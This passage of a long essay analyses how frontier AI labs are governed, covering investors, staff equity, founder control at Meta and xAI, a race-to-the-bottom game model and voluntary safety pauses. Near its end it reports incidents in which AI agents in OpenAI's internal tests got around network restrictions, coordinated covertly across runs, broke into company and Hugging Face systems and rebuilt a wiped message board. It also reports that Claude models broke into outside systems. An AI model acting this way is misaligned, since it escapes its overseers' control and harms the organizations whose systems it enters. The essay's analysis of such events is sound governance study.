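This view applies less well to a lab with several suppliers. OpenAI depended heavily on one supplier in 2023, whereas Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. If Amazon demanded a say over which models Anthropic released, Google would have a strong reason to offer more computing power without that condition. Anthropic has spent years on software that lets it move work between different makers' chips, and it is starting to lease its own data centers through partners. By Mowshowitz's count, it also had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could have gone a long time without asking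 investors for more. OpenAI has also diversified, adding Amazon, Microsoft's biggest cloud rival, as a major investor in February 2026.

This does seem to make a lab more independent of any single investor. But the protection is limited while compute is scarce, because a lab that fell out with Amazon couldn't find $110 billion of spare capacity elsewhere. The suppliers are also connected to one another. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt of a company that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

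Having rival backers does much less to protect a lab's purpose. Amazon and Google would disagree about whose chips Anthropic should use, but both would gain if it released a profitable model early. Even if a lab had ten competing investors and none could give it orders, all ten might want faster growth.

### What staff want

A lab can look for another lender or cloud provider, but it would struggle to replace several hundred researchers at once. Whether the researchers' power helps the lab's purpose depends on what they want, and most of them own shares.

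OpenAI let employees sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion in February 2024, up from $29 billion a year before, and at $500 billion in October 2025. Ignoring dilution, a holding worth $1 million at the $29 billion valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at $80 billion and $17 million at $500 billion. When the board fired Altman, outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's stock at zero, according to the Harvard Law Review article. Employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Many may also have thought that the board was wrecking the organization best placed to carry out its mission. Both motives led to the same demand, so the revolt is not evidence of which was stronger.

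The Harvard Law Review article considers paying staff partly in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals. The people measuring safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. Such awards also usually run for three years, but some dangers might appear much later.

Competitors' offers give researchers further leverage. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. OpenAI told its researchers it was reviewing their pay, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would not match individual offers.

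A lab's purpose may help it keep staff in such a market. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recent hires stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But Anthropic's valuation was also rising very quickly, which would have given staff with no interest in its purpose a reason to stay.

Equity can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat, but Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and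 had his signature on them. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's earned equity and released most former employees from the promise.

Kokotajlo's refusal is much better evidence of commitment than a petition, because he expected it to cost him a great deal. But he was one person, and he had already left.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Such pacing could slow the growth of companies the signers partly owned.

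But the letter asked for a common effort, so no signer was proposing that their own employer fall behind its rivals. Signing also required far less sacrifice than resigning. Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz interpreted this to mean that the company was willing to host outside evaluators but unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

So far, staff at a frontier lab have threatened to leave en masse only once, when this also protected their shares. People who objected to a lab's direction have mostly left individually or in small groups, which can weaken the cause they care about. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over safety, so they were not there to support its board three years later. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the people who care most about an organization's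 decline are often the first to leave, and those who remain are less likely to resist it.

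## The view that founders' control and political skill decide

A threat to walk out works only if enough people make it at once, and somebody has to organize them. A leader who understands this can win over key engineers early, find a second funder before the first becomes difficult, and put allies on the board. Some observers therefore think that leaders decide what happens to a lab, and that it lasts when one person, or a small united group, holds the votes and keeps the support of directors, funders, staff and officials.

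Votes and political skill can partly replace each other. Musk's voting shares keep him in charge of SpaceX even if he alienates people. Altman has no such shares in OpenAI, but he got his job back within days of being fired in November 2023.

### What political skill consists of

Explanations based on political skill can easily become circular, because people tend to call whoever won skillful. A fairer test is what leaders did before anyone knew the outcome. Outsiders can often observe at least five such things.

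Leaders can influence who becomes a director. In January 2025 Zuckerberg, who practices martial arts, announced that Dana White, the head of the mixed martial arts business UFC, would join Meta's board. An appointment like this shows that the leader chose the director, though it doesn't prove that the director will be docile.

They can also control what directors learn, since most of a board's information comes from the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in 2026 that the reasons included his "resistance of board oversight," according to Fortune (2026). Directors can also keep things from each other, as when Shivon Zilis sat on OpenAI's board with an undisclosed tie to Musk.

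The other three are building coalitions, securing alternatives before a conflict starts, and winning support from the public and officials. A funder's threat to leave frightens a founder much less if the founder has already spoken to another funder. Altman won official support in January 2025, when he stood beside President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a huge data center project. Musk, then one of Trump's closest advisers, publicly doubted that the project had the money.

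### Founder control in ordinary companies

Research on young companies suggests that startups are worth less when their founders keep control. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, used surveys of 6,130 American startups in technology and the life sciences. He gave each startup one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. If a startup with neither kind of control were worth $100 million, a similar one with both would be worth about $61 million to $69 million. The gap was wider among startups at least three years old.

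Wasserman argues that a startup needs money and experienced people, and that those who can supply them want a say in return. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology, gave investors three of its five board seats. The investors replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have achieved this himself but regretted losing control. At his next company, New Relic, he paid the early costs himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

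Wasserman reported that most founders of 212 American startups gave up management control long before their companies went public (reprinted in Harvard Business Review, 2011).

Data on stock market listings seem to favor control. A dual-class company has two or more classes of shares, usually with different voting power. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 15 dual-class companies among the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025. He also calculated three-year share returns after a listing, measured from the first day's closing price.

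| Listings from 1980 to 2024 | Companies | Average three-year return | Against the whole market | Against similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | 13.8 points better | 18.6 points better |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | 15.4 points worse | 2.4 points worse |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | 17.1 points worse | 12.1 points worse |
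| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | 25.8 points worse | 13.8 points worse |

The "similar companies" in the last column had about the same market value and the same ratio of accounting value to market value. In that comparison, dual-class shares made a large difference in technology and very little in other industries.

Wasserman and Ritter found opposite results, but selection could produce both even if founder control had no effect. Investors compete to fund the most promising startups and take board seats in return. Founders whose startups attract little interest keep control by default, so control is associated with low valuations. At a stock market listing, only founders whose companies investors badly want can keep control by selling shares with few votes, so control is associated with success.

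Wasserman partly dealt with this by comparing the same startup in different years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between startups. But a startup's prospects may improve between two surveys, which could both raise its valuation and attract investors who want board seats. He did not assume that control caused the lower valuations.

Timing also affects Ritter's comparison. About a fifth of the single-class technology companies went public in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble, compared with an eighth of the dual-class ones. But 18% of the dual-class companies went public in 2021, another bad year to buy new shares, compared with 2% of the single-class ones.

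Other studies give mixed results. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* compared 30 companies whose insiders held a larger share of the votes than of the equity with 30 single-class companies. The median company in the first group trailed the market by more than the median single-class company did.

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that it still does not settle whether dual-class shares make companies more or less valuable. It describes a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste that matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Investors valued the dual-class companies about 14% more highly at the end of the listing year, but less highly from the seventh year on. Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early advantage.

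Dual-class shares are also an imperfect measure of founder control. In Adams and Ferreira's data, a founder was chief executive in only about 40% of yearly observations of dual-class companies, compared with 29% for single-class companies. The evidence from ordinary companies therefore fits a modest version of the view, that a founder's control may help while the company is young and the founder's ideas are ahead of everyone else's.

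### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders realized they needed far more money and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk was then OpenAI's biggest financial backer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Under one plan, he would have held a majority of the new company and chosen four directors. Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, would each have had one seat.

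Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a board of 12, while PBS reports Musk's testimony that he first wanted four of seven seats. The two accounts are consistent if five of the 12 seats were to remain empty at first.

Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk as new investors arrived, as it had at Tesla, where he now owns about 15%. But a majority owner can usually block the sale of new shares, so the other co-founders would have had to trust him to allow those sales. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026). Altman also said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

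Musk had most of the obvious advantages. Altman recalled Musk saying that one tweet from him would make the new company "instantly worth a ton," according to The American Bazaar. Musk could also withhold money, and OpenAI's lawyer told jurors in opening statements that he stopped his $5 million quarterly donations during the talks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also had an alternative in Tesla, which had hired the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy in June 2017 while Musk sat on OpenAI's board. Altman said Musk proposed making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary.

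The other three had little except their agreement with one another. Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting in August 2017 after they refused him absolute control, and that Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). The next month Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his plan could let him become a dictator. Their alliance with Altman was not especially solid, and in the same email they asked why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive. But all three opposed giving Musk absolute control, and he could not get it without them.

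Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam testified that Musk told staff Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers (The American Bazaar (2026)). Achiam called Musk's plan to hurry toward human-level AI reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. In December 2018, Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI had no chance of mattering against Google's DeepMind without a complete overhaul (Quartz (2026)).

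Altman, Brockman and Musk all had a stake in the verdict, which favored OpenAI in May 2026, so their accounts of one another's motives deserve some caution. But they agree on the main facts. Musk sought initial control of OpenAI, failed to get it and stopped funding the lab. The remaining founders kept OpenAI independent of him but still needed funding, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

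Musk founded xAI in 2023. He had the fame and money to start again, but by then OpenAI had a five-year lead on him and the best-known product in the industry.

### The split that produced Anthropic

After Musk called Achiam a jackass, Dario Amodei and another colleague gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Amodei became OpenAI's vice president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT.

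The trial record contains less about Amodei's departure than about Musk's. In an October 2025 deposition for the case, Sutskever recalled hearing from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman would not take a firm position. This account is secondhand and comes from someone on the other side of the dispute, but it suggests that the split was about who would be in charge as well as about safety.

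Amodei's group, which had no majority on the board, left together around the end of 2020 without trying to overthrow anyone. They founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021. Amodei later said in a podcast interview that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

The coalition that failed to change OpenAI was already a working research team, so it could quickly start competing as Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders split their ownership fairly evenly, and Amodei now owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. All seven founders still shared control through their special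 voting share when the company listed that November.

The winners of OpenAI's power struggles therefore kept the company but could not stop the losers, Musk and Anthropic's founders, from competing with it. Political skill can decide who runs a lab without deciding which lab leads the industry. Musk and Anthropic's founders also kept far more control of their next companies, as Cirne did at New Relic, so that nobody could easily defeat them the same way again.

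### Meta under Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg's control makes Meta almost entirely independent of its investors, although its AI lab has no independence from him. He owns about 13% of the company and has about 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*).

He used that independence in 2022, when Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. Investors objected to his spending on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that few people were using, and one of them published an open letter asking him to cut it sharply. Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 employees but kept funding the project. The shares nearly tripled the next year, mostly because of advertising and lower costs. The metaverse division lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025.

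The same control lets Zuckerberg change direction quickly in AI. After Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, he had Meta pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labeling company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence lab and began offering researchers very large pay packages. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research group, left to start his own company. A chief executive who answered to a skeptical board might have needed months to get such an expensive reversal approved.

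Meta's growing need for money has now made Zuckerberg's control harder to maintain. Its forecasts imply that it must raise hundreds of billions of dollars (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*), and issuing ordinary new shares would dilute his voting power. He also faces a possible California wealth tax bill of $12 billion, and selling his supervoting shares to pay it would also reduce his voting power.

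In October 2026 Meta announced a solution to both problems. Its *Schedule 14C* (2026) describes a new Class C share with no vote. In January 2027 the company plans to give shareholders one Class C share for each share they own. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) explains that Meta can then sell more of these shares to raise money, or use them to pay staff.

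Zuckerberg will be able to sell his own Class C shares too. If he sold them all and Meta issued no others, he would own about 6.5% of the company but still have about 61% of the votes.

Zuckerberg's holding companies, which had 56.1% of the votes, approved Meta's non-voting share plan in writing on October 20, so Meta did not need to persuade its other shareholders. A committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the plan. Union pension funds and other shareholders have sued in Delaware to stop it, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes their argument that "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control."

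Founder control has so far protected Meta's independence from investors very well, but it has done less to keep Meta to any particular purpose in AI. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a long argument for releasing AI models openly, so that anyone could download and modify them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He may have had good reasons, but nobody else had the power to hold him to the earlier position.

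### xAI under Musk

Musk's control of xAI was at least as complete, and he used it to change the company's legal status and ownership while continuing to run it. He dropped its benefit-corporation status within about a year of its launch. In March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network he had bought when it was called Twitter. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI in a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

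Musk's control of xAI did not help him keep his researchers. He started the company with 11 co-founders, several of them from Google and DeepMind, and all 11 had reportedly left by the end of March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). One of them, Jimmy Ba, reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the models.

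Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He described the departures as part of a reorganization, reasoning that some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that the loss of staff had stalled Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. The project's leader had left only weeks after taking charge.

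A standalone lab in this condition would probably have struggled to raise money, but xAI had the backing of SpaceX, whose listing in June 2026 raised more than $85 billion. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The price was about twice Cursor's valuation nine months earlier. The purchase brought in a team with a successful product in an area where Musk had admitted that xAI was behind.

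xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By November it was called the SpaceX Super Intelligence group and had just laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

Musk's control and wealth have kept the organization going, but it is no longer a separate company or legally committed to a public benefit, and the people who built its first models have left. The contrast with Anthropic suggests that a united group may keep researchers better than a single dominant leader. Two companies are too few to establish this, especially as Anthropic's rising valuation also gave its founders a strong reason to stay.

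### When the person in control is wrong

The main objection, made by Adams and Ferreira, is that an arrangement that protects leaders with good judgment also protects those with bad judgment. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) develop this objection for investors who already believe in Musk. These investors may trust him to make SpaceX more valuable, but that gives them no reason to expect him to share the gains fairly. He could arrange deals between SpaceX and his other companies on terms that favor him.

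Musk is 54, and may be a much worse leader at 74 or 84, or leave his votes to heirs investors know nothing about. He could sell most of his shares and keep control, which would leave him with less to gain from the company's success. SpaceX has promised not to remove him, but nothing requires him to spend his time on the company.

The worry about related deals has some basis in xAI's history. In January 2026 Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI at a valuation of about $230 billion, and two months later Musk said the lab needed rebuilding. Tesla shareholders are suing him, alleging that he used their money to support his own private company. The SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's prospectus left out Musk's statement and did not discuss whether xAI had lost value (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

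Defenders of founder control reply that it is less permanent than it looks. Travis Kalanick at Uber in 2017 and Adam Neumann at WeWork in 2019 resigned as chief executive under pressure from investors, even though both had supervoting shares. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives last longer at dual-class companies. Founders who were in charge at the listing and later left stayed an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at single-class companies.

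Some economic theory even suggests that separating votes from ownership makes a change of control easier. A buyer who wants control needs only the voting shares. Because those shares are a small part of the company, the buyer and the founder have less reason to haggle over the value of the whole business.

These replies apply best to companies that need their investors' goodwill. WeWork, for example, was running out of cash when Neumann resigned. Meta earns money from advertising, and SpaceX from rockets and satellites, so Zuckerberg and Musk can resist pressure for much longer without having to sell their votes.

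Defenders also doubt that anyone else would do better. If Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, control of Meta's AI would pass to large investment funds, which have shown no particular interest in slowing it down. This is a reasonable point about Meta, but it does not apply to a lab whose founders could give their power to trustees with no financial stake in the company.

Investors can protect themselves by paying less for shares in a company that one person controls, but people whom an unsafe model might harm have no such protection. Cremers and colleagues favor letting supervoting shares expire, though no sooner than seven years after a listing. By comparison, SpaceX absorbed xAI less than three years after xAI was founded.

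## The view that competition leaves labs little choice

Zuckerberg can overrule Meta's other shareholders, but he cannot stop OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing a better model. People who think competition decides what labs do believe that boards, trusts and staff face the same limit. A lab that holds a model back for three months of extra testing gives its rivals that time to win its customers and recruit its researchers. If it does this often, it may survive but fall behind the frontier. A lab that always keeps up may remain a separate company but gradually stop following its stated purpose. New leaders would face the same rivals, so people who hold this view put more hope in rules that bind every lab than in any one lab's charter.

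### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses only its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster.

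A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each have an enmity of 1, and µ is 1. Each must choose a safety level of either 1 or 0.8 without knowing how capable either lab is. If they choose the same level, each wins half the time. If only Alder chooses 0.8, it gets a head start of 0.2, and Birch wins only if it is more capable by at least that much, which happens 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 2). Alder wins the other 68%. Its AI works in 80% of those cases, so its payoff is 0.544.

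| | Birch is careful | Birch cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder is careful | Alder 0.50, Birch 0.50 | Alder 0.32, Birch 0.544 |
| Alder cuts corners | Alder 0.544, Birch 0.32 | Alder 0.40, Birch 0.40 |

Each lab does better if both are careful (0.50 each) than if both cut corners (0.40 each). But Alder does better by cutting corners whatever Birch does. It gets 0.544 instead of 0.50 if Birch is careful, and 0.40 instead of 0.32 if Birch cuts corners. The same is true of Birch, so both cut corners and accept a 20% chance of disaster that they could have avoided. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

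In the full model, teams can choose any level of safety, and they go lower than 0.8. If nobody knows how capable anyone is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Safety falls because cutting corners hurts a team only in the cases where it would have won anyway, and those become rarer as rivals join, while the extra chance of winning from cutting corners does not shrink. Enmity determines how much a team gains by beating a rival whose AI would have worked. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

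More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's capability exactly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. The more capable team always wins in this version, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Frontier labs publish test scores with each major model, so they have a fair idea of who is ahead.

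### Where governance enters the model

Enmity describes what a team wants, and a lab's governance can affect that. Suppose trustees who care only that somebody's AI works took control of Alder, reducing its enmity to 0. Birch would still cut corners. Alder would be careful, because its payoff would be 0.864 if it was careful and 0.80 if it cut corners. The chance of disaster would fall from 20% to 13.6%. But Alder would lose the race 68% of the time, and its staff and investors might not accept that for long.

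If both labs had an enmity of 0.5, the result would depend on trust. A lab would do better by being careful if it expected its rival to be careful (0.75 against 0.704), but slightly better by cutting corners if it expected its rival to do so (0.600 against 0.592). Inspectors who could assure each lab of the other's precautions might therefore keep both careful, even without the power to punish.

The model has a single race with a single winner, but real labs release new models every few months. A lab that cuts corners may therefore provoke its rivals into doing the same, while a careful lab can earn a reputation that attracts customers and staff. Dario Amodei's "race to the top" relies on such effects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He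 reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want the job. His larger objection is that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI sooner. If, as he believes, even the best lab's precautions are inadequate, the harm from this outweighs the benefit of staying ahead. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

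### What labs say and what they do alone

Anthropic changed its own safety policy in February 2026 for reasons close to those in the race model. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but the revision dropped this unilateral promise. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company now promised a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Similarly, the leader in the race model can be careful only because it is ahead.

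On September 12, 2026, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for anyone else. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Only the second and third would directly limit anyone's speed.

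*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz read it, also made any slowdown conditional on others joining.

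So far this fits the view that competition leaves labs little choice. But both companies did slow down on their own.

OpenAI went first, pausing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, in August 2026. The pause lasted two weeks for the newest models it planned to release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, according to 刘 (2026), *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored. At the time, investors were complaining that the company's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

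Anthropic followed on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, so the announcement did not set off an immediate sell-off, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

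These decisions rule out the strongest form of the view, that no lab can slow down alone, but they are consistent with a weaker form, that rivals limit how long a lab can wait. Amodei's November essay gives a rough idea of that limit. He suggested a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own (BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). The two rules may not cover the same models, but the company seems willing to accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to do the same.

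Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a lab has stopped a training run for safety or because stopping suited it. 刘 reported that some internet users reacting to OpenAI's announcement wondered whether other labs would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. By September OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, so training less may have had commercial advantages. Evaluators inside a lab could check whether it had stopped a run and why, which makes Amodei's first step more useful than it might seem.

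### Rules that would bind every lab

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Labs can pursue both aims only if they can compete in some ways while cooperating on the limits.

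Rivals that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from restricting competition. Amodei acknowledged in September that, for this reason, some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. In a November essay, he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities.

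In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central regulator could keep up with the technology. He proposes that governments authorize several competing private bodies to inspect labs. Joining would be voluntary, and labs that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Under a voluntary scheme, the most reckless lab can stay out, and every careful lab still has to compete with it. This is less of a problem the more labs want the legal protection. Amodei would make his rules compulsory, and he rejects Ball's trade. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei argues that a company that obeys an AI law should still have to pay for harm it carelessly causes.

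National rules have a similar gap, because an American law cannot slow a lab in China. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

### What safety policies say about oversight

If competition decided everything, companies facing the same rivals would probably write similar safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the policies that 12 AI companies had published on catastrophic risks. They took 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored each policy against them.

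Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best commitment made by any of the 12 on each point would have scored 54%. Rivalry therefore does not by itself explain the low scores, since each of those commitments had already been accepted by at least one competitor.

Scores for oversight by the board differed even more. OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 25%, while nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic did much better on having a senior executive responsible for risk, where it scored 75% and the median company scored zero.

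Stelling and colleagues scored what the policies said, and they warn that a company's conduct may differ from its documents. Their scores therefore don't show that OpenAI's board watches safety more closely than Anthropic's. A company can lose points because its safety policy omits an arrangement that appears in its charter, or gain them for a committee that seldom meets.

Two other findings partly support the view that competition matters more. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing serious steps like pausing development. Several also compared their own models' risk with the risk competitors' models already posed. If every lab did this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

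California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Anthropic earned that much about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A lab that would lose more from a delay than from a fine could choose to pay the fine rather than delay.

### OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's directors

The events of the following summer are a useful test of OpenAI's high score for board oversight. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have been separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody directed the individual steps. After OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped their message board, the agents built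 another board within days of the tests restarting.

OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up. Directors can act only on what they know, and a board that depends on management for information would probably have learned of this serious problem later than the engineers did.

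It is not publicly known when OpenAI's directors first heard about the traffic, what they asked, or whether the safety committee considered stopping the tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new monitoring and security measures that August, and Altman explained the training pause in public. The directors may have insisted on the pause, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

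California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case could force the company to hand over emails and board minutes that would answer some of these questions.

Holding the directors responsible would be harder. Under Delaware law, shareholders who accuse directors of poor oversight must usually show bad faith, meaning that the board either made no real effort to have serious risks reported to it or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2019, Delaware's highest court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. OpenAI has a safety committee, so a similar case would probably depend on whether the warnings from May had reached that committee.

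The incident also showed a limit of any power to block releases, the safety committee's best-known power. These agents did their damage in internal tests, before any release.

Anthropic had similar trouble despite its different structure. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Competition may have led both labs to test dangerous skills without enough care. Both labs may also have not known how to contain agents with those skills, which would have been a problem even without a rival.

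### Who can say no?

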